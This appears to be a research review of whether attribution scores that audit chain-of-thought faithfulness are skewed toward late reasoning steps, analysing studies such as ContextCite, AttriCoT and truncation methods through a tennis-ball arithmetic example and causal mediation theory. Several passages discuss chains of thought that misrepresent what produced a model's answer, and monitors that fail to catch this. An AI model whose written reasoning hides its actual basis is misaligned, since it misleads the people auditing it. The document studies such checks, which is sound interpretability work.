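# Does position in the text distort attribution-based checks of chain-of-thought reasoning?

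## Attribution scores and the question of late steps

A chain of thought is the series of steps, usually a sentence or a paragraph each, that a language model writes before its answer. Attribution methods give each step a score for how much it contributed to that answer. Auditors use these scores to judge whether the written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the answer. The scores often rise towards the end of the chain. This rise has several possible causes, not all of which are related to the quality of the reasoning.

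A grade-school problem shows the difficulty. In an example from Ferrao, Basar and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Counts?*, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans with 3 balls in each, and the model has to work out his new total. A model might write:

1. Roger starts with 5 balls.
2. Two cans of 3 balls make 6 balls.
3. 5 + 6 = 11.

It then gives the answer, 11. Suppose an attribution method scores the steps 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 (invented numbers). At face value, the model relied mainly on the addition and much less on the multiplication, but the addition needed the 6 from the multiplication. A method that favoured the last step could also have given 0.7 to any sentence in third place. So the 0.7 might reflect the method, how the model treats recent text, or the arithmetic.

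### From tokens to an answer

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A program picks one, appends it and runs the model again on the longer sequence. The probability of a whole text is then a product of such predictions, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write as:

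P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The same formula covers both reasoning and answering. The final 11 is another next-token prediction, and the model's input at that point includes the three steps as well as the question. It therefore makes sense to ask what each step contributed.

The standard design for these models is the transformer. It keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position and updates the vectors layer by layer. Most operations in a layer treat every position separately. The exception is attention, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, introduce in simplified form as a weighted sum:

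aᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ xⱼ, summed over all j ≤ i

Here xⱼ is the vector at position j, and the weight αᵢⱼ sets how much of it goes into the result at position i. The weights for each i are positive and add up to 1. A real model computes many such sums in parallel in every layer, each with its own learned way of setting the weights. *Sightline* (2026) explains that attention is the only operation in a standard transformer that moves information from one token position to another.

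The condition j ≤ i is the causal mask, which lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. The first token of Roger's problem can therefore influence more positions than the last token of step 3, which can influence only what follows that step. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out that the model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, the only one with access to the whole input. Whatever step 1 contributes to the answer has to reach that position, directly through attention or by way of the tokens in between. Whether this architecture favours early or late text by construction is a theoretical question, and the answer depends partly on how the model encodes position.

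### What auditors want from a score

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues argue that responsible deployment requires auditing a model's reasoning as well as its outputs, because a chain can be persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its decision. For example, a chain might justify a medical diagnosis but omit the spurious correlation the model relied on. One of their requirements is causal relevance. If an auditor can negate an assertion in the chain and still get the same answer, the assertion was irrelevant to the conclusion.

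Attribution scores extend this kind of check to every step at once. An auditor looks for mismatches, such as a step that the text presents as decisive but that scores close to zero, or an incidental remark with a very high score. The same concern arises in chain-of-thought monitoring, where an overseer reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) note in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* that such monitoring assumes the writing reflects the computation that produces the answer. If the model reaches its answer without using the written steps, they are only an after-the-fact account.

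Attribution scores concentrated on late steps are hard to interpret because an auditor would also expect low scores on early steps if the reasoning were decorative. If position alone can produce those low scores, an audit may reject a sound chain, or pass a bad one because its last line scored well. Most of the evidence on how often this happens comes from open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) with 1 to 32 billion parameters, so applying it to the largest commercial systems involves some guesswork.

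### Four families of method

Gradient methods measure how much the output would change if each token's input vector changed slightly, then combine the token scores within a step. Integrated gradients, a refinement, adds up these sensitivities along a path from a blank baseline input to the real input, so the scores sum to the difference between the outputs for those two inputs.

Attention methods start from the weights αᵢⱼ, on the idea that text that receives more weight matters more. Because a weight in one layer doesn't show what reached the output, some of these methods trace the weights back through all the layers to the input.

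Removal methods delete or mask steps and record how far the probability of the original answer falls. Leave-one-out removes one step at a time. ContextCite, which Ferrao and colleagues apply to reasoning steps, removes many different combinations of steps and fits a linear model whose coefficients are the scores.

In resampling methods, the model replaces a step with different text and continues to a new answer. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) repeats this 100 times for each sentence and scores the sentence by the distance between the distributions of answers with and without it.

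The first three families keep the rest of the chain as the model wrote it, while resampling discards everything after the chosen point. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the difference between asking what mattered within a single given chain and asking what shifts the whole range of chains the model might have written. A step can matter a lot in one sense and little in the other. How the model represents the step internally is a separate question from both.

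### Five explanations for a late-heavy profile

The 0.7 may be an artifact of how the method calculates scores. For example, if it sums token scores within each step, longer steps tend to score higher, and a chain that ends on a long step will get a rising profile for that reason alone. One warning sign is disagreement between methods on the same chain and model. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) compares methods in roughly this way, recording the position of each method's highest score.

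*Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution from Bau Lab, recommends another check, which is to run the method on a copy of the model with random weights. If the method gives the same results for both models, it isn't measuring anything the trained model learned. This check isn't conclusive, because both models have the same causal mask, and a positional preference that comes from the architecture would be a real property of the model. Changing the text and seeing how the answers change gives stronger evidence. If changing the last step barely affects the output but the step still gets a high score, the fault is in the method.

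The model may have a real recency bias, giving extra weight to text near the end regardless of content. A high score for a late step is then correct, and the bias lies in the model rather than the attribution method. To detect this, researchers hold content constant and vary position. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, move a ten-word window along a text one word at a time, so that the same words appear in every position, and repeat the measurement with the text's words scrambled. If the scores vary with position in the same way under both conditions, the meaning of the words can't be the cause.

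An apparent recency bias in attribution scores could still be an artifact of the attribution method. To tell the two apart, researchers need a test that doesn't use attribution scores. *Reasoning or Retrieval?* (2025) inserts the same hint at the beginning or end of a chain and counts how often the model's answer changes. If the hint changes the answer clearly more often at the end, the model itself has a recency bias.

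The last step may score highly because it does real computation. Roger's total comes from the addition, and many word problems finish with the operation that yields the result. If this is the explanation, moving the decisive calculation to the middle of the chain and ending with an irrelevant remark about tennis should move the peak to the middle.

Changing the content of the step should also change the answer in a predictable way. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane test this by replacing the model's internal activations at one stated step with activations from a run in which that step named something else. They count a success only when the model gives the one answer that the replacement implies. Requiring a specific answer matters because almost any damage to a chain can change what the model answers. In the tennis-ball chain, the equivalent would be to change the last step to "5 + 9", leave out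 the result and see whether the model answers 14.

An early step can affect the answer through later steps. Step 2 produced the 6, and step 3 already contains it. If we change step 2 to say 9 balls but leave step 3 as it is, the model still has "5 + 6 = 11" in front of its answer. It may well answer 11, which would make step 2 seem not to matter. If we let the model rewrite step 3 after the change, it will probably write "5 + 9 = 14". The first procedure measures the direct effect of step 2, and the second measures its total effect.

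This explanation applies when the gap between the two is large. Bogdan and colleagues raise the same possibility for longer chains, where a late calculation may be necessary for the answer but follow almost automatically from an earlier decision about how to approach the problem. A score that gives most of the direct effect to step 3 is accurate, but the low score on step 2 does not measure that step's whole contribution.

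Many chains end with a line that states the answer, such as "The answer is 11". With that line in the input, the model can produce the right token by copying, and the line will get a high attribution score regardless of which step produced the answer. Even without an answer line, step 3 of the example contains the 11. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) distinguishes between writing a chain and processing it once it is finished. A model may compute its way through every step while writing the chain, then simply copy the answer from the text when it later processes the finished chain.

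The test for copying is to delete the answer line, keep all the reasoning and measure again. If the importance of the late text drops sharply, the line was responsible for it. Garcia also uses a harsher version, in which a wrong answer line follows correct reasoning. A model that copies will give the wrong answer, while one that works from the steps will give the right one. Recency bias would also favour a closing line, so it helps to move the line to the front of the chain as well. If the model is copying, the line should keep its high score there, but under recency bias the high score should go to whatever text now comes last.

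Of these five explanations, only the artifact is a fault of the method. More than one can also apply at once. For example, the last step of a chain can both contribute to the reasoning and restate the result, in a model that already favors recent text.

### Two senses of faithfulness

Both the scores and the reasoning can be called "faithful", and the two uses are easy to confuse. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties of model explanations in general: faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. They treat a heat-map of scores over a text as a set of claims about which parts mattered. Such claims can be tested by erasing the parts with the highest scores, which should change the decision.

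*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) turns this into a formal definition with two conditions. First, the scores must predict the observed effects of a stated family of interventions, within a stated tolerance. Second, the interventions must be of a kind that the model's training covered. The second condition is hard for removal methods to meet, because a chain with a missing step is unusual text, and some of the drop in the answer's probability may come from that unusualness rather than from losing the step's content.

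Reasoning is faithful if the written steps match the model's computation, and it can be unfaithful even when the attribution scores are accurate. If the model remembered Roger's problem from its training data and would have answered 11 with or without the steps, an accurate method would give all three steps scores near zero, correctly showing that the reasoning is unfaithful. If the model instead used every step as written, a method biased towards later steps could still return 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The reasoning would then be faithful and the attribution unfaithful, but an auditor who saw only the scores could easily conclude the reverse.

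Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property, since every explanation simplifies and a determined critic can always find a counterexample. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs. For the tennis-ball chain, it is therefore useful to measure how much of the 0.7 any other sentence would have received in the same position.

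## What attribution methods report on reasoning chains

Ferrao and colleagues give the clearest report of scores rising towards the end of a chain. They conclude that attribution scores "excessively emphasize the final reasoning step, particularly in incorrect generations". "Excessively" implies that the last step scored higher than it should have, but they did not measure what its score should have been.

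The study used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 1.5 billion parameters, and MGSM, a benchmark of 250 grade-school maths problems in English and ten other languages. It covered English, French, German, Chinese and Bengali. The prompt included eight worked examples, and a software constraint held the model's output to a fixed format: a heading, one to eight steps on separate lines, the phrase "The answer is", and a number. Each step's score is its contribution to that number.

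### How ContextCite scores a step

Ferrao and colleagues took their main method from Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, who wanted to find which sentences of a document a model had used in its response. ContextCite removes random subsets of the sentences, with every subset equally likely. Each time, it records the probability f that the model gives to its original response. It then fits a linear equation:

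log(f / (1 − f)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Each v is 1 if its sentence is kept and 0 if it is removed, and the weights w are the attribution scores. The left side is the log-odds of the response, which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear fit better than a probability does. The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that sets small weights to zero, which greatly reduces computation when only a few sentences matter. In one example, 32 random removals were enough for a document of 98 sentences.

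Ferrao and colleagues also ran 32 removals per response. For chains this short that is plenty, since three steps have only eight subsets.

In the example of Roger's tennis balls, suppose the model's log-odds for the answer 11 are 4 whenever step 3 is in the text, because the text then contains "5 + 6 = 11". Without step 3, they are 1 if both earlier steps remain, 0 if one remains and −1 if neither does. A ContextCite-style linear fit to all eight subsets of the steps gives them scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 4. Deleting one step at a time from the full chain gives 0, 0 and 3. The linear fit gives the early steps some credit because half of the subsets leave out step 3, and the early steps then affect the log-odds. Both methods score the last step far above the others, although this invented model is not biased toward recent text.

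### Slopes in five languages

Ferrao and colleagues rescaled each step's position to run from 0 (first) to 1 (last) and fitted a straight line to the scores, separately for right and wrong answers.

| Language | Accuracy | Responses in the required format | Slope, right answers | Slope, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 59.2% | 54% | 5.24 | 6.54 |
| French | 48.8% | 92% | 4.59 | 4.47 |
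| German | 37.6% | 74% | 4.98 | 5.27 |
| Chinese | 35.2% | 98% | 4.96 | 4.44 |
| Bengali | 3.6% | 64% | 9.31 | 12.73 |

All ten slopes are positive, and in every language the last step was the most frequent top scorer. On ContextCite's log-odds scale, a slope of 5.24 is large. It means that keeping the last step multiplies the odds of the original answer by about 190 times as much as keeping the first one does. (A figure caption describes the scores as "out of 1", which is hard to square with slopes of this size.)

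Ferrao and colleagues explain the rise by noting that the last step usually contains the final calculation. That step usually also contains the resulting number, so copying the number into the answer could be enough to give the step a high score. They ran no position control, such as moving the calculation to an earlier line, so their results don't show that the emphasis on the last step is excessive.

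The claim about incorrect answers is even weaker. The slope is steeper for wrong answers in English, German and Bengali, but not in French or Chinese. The German difference (0.29) is smaller than the Chinese difference (0.52), which is in the opposite direction, and the slopes have no error bars. The English figures also exclude 46% of the responses because ContextCite needed chains in an exact format. Some of the excluded responses had their final answer inside the reasoning steps, so the filter may well have removed a particular kind of chain.

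Even a real difference between right and wrong answers could arise in a model that uses its chain sensibly. Such a model would depend more on the last step when that step contains the error. If step 3 of Roger's chain is "5 + 6 = 12", nothing else in the text supports 12, so deleting that step should make the model much less likely to answer 12. When the answer is 11, the question and the earlier steps also support it.

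Bengali has the steepest slopes but the least evidence for them. Its chains averaged 1.04 steps, so nearly all of them had just one. A step's position is its index divided by the number of steps minus one, which for a single step is zero divided by zero and therefore undefined. The slope for right answers has even less support, because an accuracy of 3.6% on 250 problems means nine correct answers. However, Ferrao and colleagues call the first category of steps "First/Preamble", which suggests that the fixed heading may have counted as a step. In that case a Bengali slope exists, but it mostly compares one line of reasoning with a heading. The slopes in the other languages would also start from a line that contains no reasoning.

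An appendix repeats the analysis on a model of the same size trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. The slopes for right answers fell to 1.66 in English and 1.23 in Chinese. In Chinese, the last step had the top score in 42% of chains, down from 81%. Ferrao and colleagues describe this as a "less myopic" way of reasoning. The flatter slopes are evidence against the idea that ContextCite produces a steep rise on any chain. But the new model also wrote about 6 steps per English problem, compared with 3.5 for the old one, so each last step probably contained a smaller share of the reasoning. The flatter slopes are therefore consistent with a change in the chains as well as a change in how the model uses them.

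### The gradient case study

In a small case study limited to English, French and German, the same team applied a gradient method to eight problems per language. The scores again rose along the chain.

They then changed the questions by negating a sentence ("He does not buy 2 more cans of tennis balls") or adding an irrelevant one about Roger drinking soda. The last step kept the highest scores in both versions. This result adds little, because the reasoning stayed in the same order and the model still finished with a calculation.

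Because ContextCite and gradients agree, a quirk of one algorithm is a less likely cause. Their agreement can't distinguish recency bias from real dependence, since either would raise both sets of scores. The heat maps may also be numerically unreliable. Correct answers had a reported probability of 1, where the gradient of the probability is close to zero, so the maps compare the relative sizes of very small numbers.

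### Scoring every step against every later step

Wei and colleagues' method, AttriCoT, scores each part of the text against the answer and against everything else that comes after that part. It can therefore be used to test whether the last step is special or whether any step looks important when scored against the text just after it.

AttriCoT first splits the text into units, which are sentences or lines in the question and paragraphs in the chain and the final answer. If a chain has more than 100 paragraphs, AttriCoT merges neighbouring ones until 100 are left.

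AttriCoT then deletes one unit at a time and runs the model over the shortened text. Each run computes the probability of every remaining token without generating new text, and AttriCoT averages the log probabilities over the tokens of each remaining unit. One run therefore shows how a deletion affects every later unit. If we delete step 2 of Roger's chain, the same run shows how much less predictable both "5 + 6 = 11" and the answer become.

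The last stage fits one linear equation for each unit t of the model's output:

average log probability of unit t ≈ γ_t + Σ α_{s,t} · [question unit s is present] + Σ β_{τ,t} · [earlier output unit τ is present]

Each bracket equals 1 or 0, and the coefficients α and β are the attribution scores. Wei and colleagues call these structural equations, meaning that they should predict the effect of intervening on a unit as well as describe a correlation.

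In the default version, the regression fits exactly because there is one deletion for each unknown score, plus the original text for the constant γ. Each score is therefore the fall in log probability when that unit is deleted, which is leave-one-out applied to all pairs of units. AttriCoT-2x, a version that requires more computation, also deletes random pairs, so its regression has to find a best fit.

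Wei and colleagues tested the method on five datasets with four reasoning models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. One model was Qwen3-8B, and the other three, whose names start with DS, had learned from DeepSeek's reasoning models. The datasets were GSM8K (grade-school maths), MATH500 (harder maths), GPQA-Diamond (PhD-level science), MMLU-Pro (14 subjects) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles).

They measure a method's quality with a perturbation curve. For each output unit, they delete the earlier unit that the method ranks highest, then the top two, and so on up to 20% of the earlier units, and plot how far the output unit's log probability falls. A good ranking makes it fall quickly, so a larger area under the curve is better. The closest competitor was the sentence-masking method of Bogdan and colleagues, which scores a removal by how far it shifts the model's whole next-token distribution. Each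 cell below gives the area for AttriCoT and then for masking.

| Dataset | DS-Llama-8B | DS-Qwen-14B | DS-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 231.0 / 195.6 | 216.7 / 181.8 | 138.6 / 123.4 | 166.6 / 161.3 |
| MATH500 | 265.5 / 234.9 | 256.1 / 221.3 | 98.4 / 84.2 | 147.6 / 134.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 253.5 / 223.2 | 264.4 / 228.2 | 131.9 / 118.8 | 139.6 / 127.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 166.8 / 149.2 | 203.0 / 176.0 | 65.2 / 54.3 | 84.9 / 70.3 |
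| ZebraLogic | 277.1 / 273.7 | 347.6 / 335.3 | 174.2 / 173.7 | 291.7 / 292.4 |

AttriCoT does better in 19 of the 20 comparisons, though the two methods score nearly the same on ZebraLogic. Asking a language model to rank the units gives much worse results. On GSM8K, the best such ranking for each model scores between 62 and 154.

The evaluation favours AttriCoT because both use the same kind of deletion and the same log probabilities. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that leave-one-out is by definition the best possible ranking when the test removes only one unit, so no other method can beat AttriCoT at the first point of the curve. If deleting a paragraph leaves strange text and the strangeness lowers the log probability, the same error affects both AttriCoT's scores and the test of those scores.

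There is also no baseline that ranks the most recent units first. It would take almost no computation, and the distance results below suggest it would do well. Without it, nobody can tell how much of AttriCoT's 231 on GSM8K comes from finding the right paragraphs and how much from picking nearby ones.

### Influence over distance

When Wei and colleagues averaged the scores by the number of steps between two parts of the chain, influence fell quickly over the first few steps of separation and then flattened into a long tail. The rate of decline was similar for all four models, except that influence fell noticeably more slowly for Qwen3-8B on ZebraLogic.

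This puts the slopes of Ferrao and colleagues in a different light. Suppose a step has influence 1 on whatever comes next, 0.5 on the text after that, then 0.25 and 0.125. In a four-step chain, the answer would give its steps scores of 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, which is a late-heavy profile. But step 4 would give the steps before it scores of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Every part of the text has a late-heavy profile of its own, and the last step tops the list for the answer only because it is next to it. (The distance curves leave out the final answer, so extending them to it is an inference.)

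The decay has several possible causes. The models may prefer recent text. Each paragraph may also continue the calculation in the one before, as in most worked solutions. Deletion could exaggerate the effect, since a paragraph that opens with "So that gives us 11" reads oddly once the text it refers to is deleted. The long tail does rule out the possibility that the models use only the last few paragraphs.

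### The averaging artifact

Wei and colleagues first summarised each step by its average influence on everything after it. In 13 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, this average rose sharply at the end of the chain. They traced the rise to the averaging, so it is not evidence that late steps matter most.

Suppose again that every step has influence 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on over the units that follow it. For a step followed by two units, the average is (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. For a step followed by 50 units, the sum is almost exactly 2, so the average is about 2 / 50 = 0.04. The later step scores nearly 19 times as high, even though both have the same pattern of influence. This happens because the sum never exceeds 2, while the number it is divided by grows with the length of the remaining chain. Any influence that fades with distance will raise the scores of later steps in this way.

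Their repair is an exponentially weighted average. The next unit gets weight 1, the one after it r, then r², and so on, with r between 0 and 1:

weighted influence = (b₁ + r·b₂ + r²·b₃ + …) / (1 + r + r² + …)

Here b₁, b₂ and so on are the sizes of the step's scores on the units that follow. Distant units add little to the numerator or the denominator. Wei and colleagues chose r so that, in a long chain, 90% of the weight falls within a span of units as long as the average final answer. Even the last step of the chain is therefore followed by most of the units that carry weight. In the example, r = 0.5 corresponds to a final answer of three or four paragraphs, and the two averages become 0.83 and 0.67. This removes most of the gap, but a slight rise at the end could still come from the arithmetic.

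With this weighting, the steep rises disappeared and the middle of each curve became roughly flat, but the ends still differed. For DS-Llama-8B and DS-Qwen-14B, influence fell at the end of the chain on the two maths datasets and rose on the other three. For DS-Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-8B, it fell on all five. Influence therefore rose in six combinations of model and dataset and fell in fourteen, so there was no general pattern of late steps mattering more. The comparison is imperfect because the text after the last step is the final answer, which often summarises the solution, while the text after a middle step is more reasoning.

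*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) uses gradients to measure the influence between all pairs of steps, then ranks steps by their plain average influence on later ones to decide which to remove. If gradient influence also fades with distance, late steps will move up that ranking regardless of their content.

The same arithmetic may affect another result of Wei and colleagues. They divided the average score of the question's units by the average score of all earlier units. This ratio dips early, then peaks between 50% and 80% of the way through the output. They suggest that the model goes back to the question to check its answer. However, as the chain grows, the average over all earlier units includes more distant text, so it should fall by itself and push the ratio up. When they used sums instead of averages, the question's share started high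 and gradually declined.

### Scores that stop at the nearest text

Several groups started from the criticism that attribution credits a model's intermediate text and misses the original source. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (2026) applies this criticism to reasoning chains, arguing that existing tools tend to credit the model's own reasoning over the input. Its method, FlashTrace, recursively scores what led to the answer, then what led to that text. Even one extra round made the scores more faithful.

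The largest measured effect comes from conversations. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) collected 685 conversations between users and AI agents and built a graph for each of 3,970 passages, showing which earlier turns the information came from. Single-pass attribution recovered 11–38% of the original sources, while a recursive version, which repeats the attribution on each turn it finds, recovered 82–94%. The paper tested five scoring methods, including ContextCite.

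In one of their examples, an airline's customer service agent tells a user that travel insurance will cover a full refund. The relevant facts are the user's stated health reason and an insurance field that the agent looked up much earlier. Single-pass attribution gave its highest score to the turn just before the claim. That turn confirmed a cancellation and didn't mention insurance.

These results show two different failures. When an intermediate turn restates a fact, a high score for that turn is partly correct, since the model may well have read the fact there. The cancellation turn had nothing to restate, so its score seems more likely to reflect a preference for nearby text, in the model or in the method. The recall figures don't separate the two failures. They also depend on graphs that language models drew, of which humans checked a sample. These graphs record where information came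 from, which isn't always what the model used.

Walker and Ewetz (2025) address the same problem in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*. Their method, CAGE, builds a graph of how each piece of generated text depends on the prompt and on earlier generated text, then adds up the contributions along all the paths. It improved the faithfulness of existing methods by up to 40% on average. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that read images, using a matrix of scores between all pairs of tokens. In Roger's chain, such a method would pass some of the last step's score back to the multiplication, because the multiplication produced the 6. The scores would then be less concentrated on the late steps, even though the model and the text had not changed.

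### Two cases with a known answer

For real reasoning chains, nobody knows the correct attribution scores. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding a made-up password in irrelevant text and asking the model for it at the end. Only the instructions, the password sentence and the question should receive any score. They tested seven attribution methods, mainly on LLaMA-2-7B. Even with the shortest texts, more than half of the total score went to irrelevant words, and at 10,000 tokens the share exceeded 90%.

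Some of that growth is unavoidable, since longer prompts have more irrelevant words that can receive small erroneous scores. But beyond 2,000 tokens, several methods came close to a baseline that gives every token the same score. The stray scores fell mostly on common words such as "the" and on sentence and paragraph breaks. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the methods give words high scores for being frequent or prominently placed, even when those words don't affect the output. Attribution methods can therefore produce large artifacts, and position may be one cause.

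*Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) has a case where a late-heavy profile is accurate. Its models are tiny two-layer transformers that solve graph problems, and their intermediate "thoughts" are vectors instead of sentences. About half of the attention in the first layer goes to the last thought. To test whether the models depended on it, the researchers kept one thought intact, replaced the earlier ones with random noise and let the model recompute the rest. The model could rebuild the chain from that one thought, but destroying it broke the chain. The earlier thoughts were still necessary, because the model needed them to build the last one. It is unclear how far this applies to large models that reason in text.

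### Cutting the chain short

Truncation gives a quite different profile. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) cuts the chain after each sentence, prompts the model to answer immediately and records its confidence. A sentence's score is the gain in confidence when it is added to the text. Every sentence is therefore the last one when it is scored, which removes most of the advantage of being close to the answer.

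They ran this on three models of 14 to 26 billion parameters, using problems in maths, logic and science. Confidence tended to jump at a single sentence. For gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the largest gain on maths problems was typically 4.6 times the next largest. On average, the jump came closer to the middle of the chain than to its end. It often came after 13–23% of the chain in gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, a Google model, and after 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b. Later sentences changed confidence little, even when they appeared to recheck the answer.

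Truncation has its own bias, towards early text. The first sentence that makes the answer available gets all the credit, even if a later one reaches the same result by another route. Leave-one-out could instead score both sentences near zero, because deleting either one might have no effect while the other still states the result. Scalena and colleagues also left out every problem that the model could solve without reasoning, so their averages describe chains that contributed to the answer.

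As a further check, they changed numbers on either side of the jump in gpt-oss-20b's chains. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they altered 20% of the numbers before the jump, and in 95% when they altered numbers after it. The two conditions weren't quite equal, because when they altered the earlier numbers they also cut off the rest of the chain, so no later text could correct the damage. When they altered the later numbers, they left the whole earlier part intact.

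In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) put a mistake into step k, deleted everything after it and measured how far the model's confidence fell below its level with the full, correct chain. They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 100 problems from each of three tasks. They report that the effect peaked 70–85% of the way through the chain and conclude that later steps contribute little.

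The peaks in the paper's own table are less consistent, ranging from 63% to 100% of the way through the chain across all nine combinations. On 16-step logic problems, two of the three models peaked at the last step and the third at step 11. On arithmetic, the table lists 8-step chains with peaks at step 5 or 6, while the text puts the peak at step 5 of 6.

The design also makes early and late scores hard to compare, because it drops every step after the one with the error, so tests of earlier steps remove more of the chain. Ye and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that a low score at step k could mean that the model barely uses that step or that the steps before it were already enough. They suggest replacing the step and keeping the rest of the chain, which would measure the step's direct effect.

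## Direct and total effects of a reasoning step

A late-heavy profile can arise even in a model that has no preference for recent text. This happens when each step in the chain uses the result of the one before and the attribution method keeps the later steps as written.

Suppose ten steps keep a running total, and the model copies its answer from whichever step states the final total, regardless of that step's position. Deleting any of the first nine steps leaves the final total in the text, so the answer stays the same and those steps score zero. Deleting the tenth step removes the final total, so that step gets all the credit. If we instead change a number in step 3 and let the model rewrite steps 4 to 10, every later total changes, and so does the answer. Changing a number in any other step also changes the answer, so by this measure all ten steps matter equally.

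### Definitions from mediation analysis

Causal mediation analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with causes acting through something in between, called the mediator. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) gives the example of how much of the effect of quitting smoking on heart attacks bypasses high blood pressure. Robins and Greenland formalised this direct part in 1992 as the "pure direct effect". Pearl renamed it the "natural" direct effect in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013), a paper that dates from 2001.

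In a chain of two steps, the second step is the mediator. Let s₁ be the first step as written and s₁′ an altered version. S₂(s₁) is the second step that the model writes after s₁. Y(a, b) is 1 if the model answers 11 when the text contains first step a and second step b, and 0 otherwise. Pearl's definitions then become:

total effect = E[Y(s₁′, S₂(s₁′))] − E[Y(s₁, S₂(s₁))]

direct effect = E[Y(s₁′, S₂(s₁))] − E[Y(s₁, S₂(s₁))]

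indirect effect = E[Y(s₁, S₂(s₁′))] − E[Y(s₁, S₂(s₁))]

E is the average over the model's random sampling. The direct effect comes from altering the first step while keeping the original second step. The total effect comes from altering the first step and letting the second change in response. The indirect effect comes from keeping the original first step and replacing the second with what the model would have written after the altered first step.

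### The tennis balls again

If we drop the opening line of Roger's chain, s₁ is "2 cans of 3 balls make 6" and s₂ is "5 + 6 = 11". We assume the model answers with whatever total s₂ states.

| First step | Second step | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| make 6 | 5 + 6 = 11 | 11 |
| deleted | 5 + 6 = 11 | 11 |
| make 5 | 5 + 6 = 11 | 11 |
| make 5 | 5 + 5 = 10 (written anew) | 10 |
| make 6 | 5 + 5 = 10 (swapped in) | 10 |

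Deleting the first step, or changing its 6 to 5, leaves the answer at 11 as long as the second step stays the same, so the direct effect is zero. The total effect also includes the first step's influence through the second step. If the model rewrites the second step after the change, the answer becomes 10 and the total effect is −1, the largest possible.

Here the direct and indirect effects add up to the total, but Pearl shows that this holds only in special cases, such as linear systems. In general, the total effect of a change equals its direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. For example, suppose a more careful model detects contradictions and answers 11 if either step supports 11. Changing only one of the steps leaves the answer at 11, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero. Changing both gives 10, so the total effect is −1.

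A direct effect also depends on what the later step says. If the second step were "Now add the two numbers", changing 6 to 5 in the first step would probably change the answer from 11 to 10. Pearl calls an effect measured at a chosen value of the mediator a controlled direct effect. His example is a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the treatment works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect of the treatment is zero because it is measured at the untreated patient's aspirin level, which is zero, but the controlled direct effect with aspirin is not zero. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) describes controlled effects as closer to direct manipulation and natural effects as closer to the underlying mechanism. When an attribution method keeps one written chain fixed, the controlled effect at that chain's text equals the natural effect.

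No reasoning step comes between the last step and the answer, so the last step's direct and total effects are the same. Earlier steps can also affect the answer through later text, and a direct-effect score leaves out this influence. We would therefore expect direct effects to rise from earlier to later steps in a sound calculation that builds towards its result.

### The whole chain as mediator

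In *Making Reasoning Matter*, an early application of these ideas to language models, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) treated the question as the cause and the entire chain as a single mediator. To measure the direct effect, they changed the question and kept the original chain. To measure the indirect effect, they kept the original question and supplied the chain for the changed question. In Roger's case, the indirect test would pair the original question with a chain about cans of 4 balls.

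Paul and colleagues measured both effects as losses of accuracy in twelve models. On grade-school maths, ChatGPT had an indirect effect of 56 percentage points and a direct effect of 1, while GPT-4 had an indirect effect of 21 and a direct effect of 30. They concluded that models do not reliably use their reasoning, and built a training method, FRODO, to make small models depend on it more. But they also noticed that GPT-4 often rejected the altered maths steps and then wrote correct ones. A low indirect effect can therefore mean that a model checked and corrected its chain. The split can't show whether early or late steps produced the effect, because it treats the chain as one unit.

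### Which change, and compared with what

The total effect of step 1 depends on how we change the step. If we delete "2 cans of 3 balls make 6" and regenerate, the model can work out the 6 from the question, and the total effect may be close to zero. If we have the model rewrite the step, it will probably write 6 again, with the same result. Only planting a 5 in place of the 6 gives a total effect of −1, and only if the model uses the 5 instead of correcting it.

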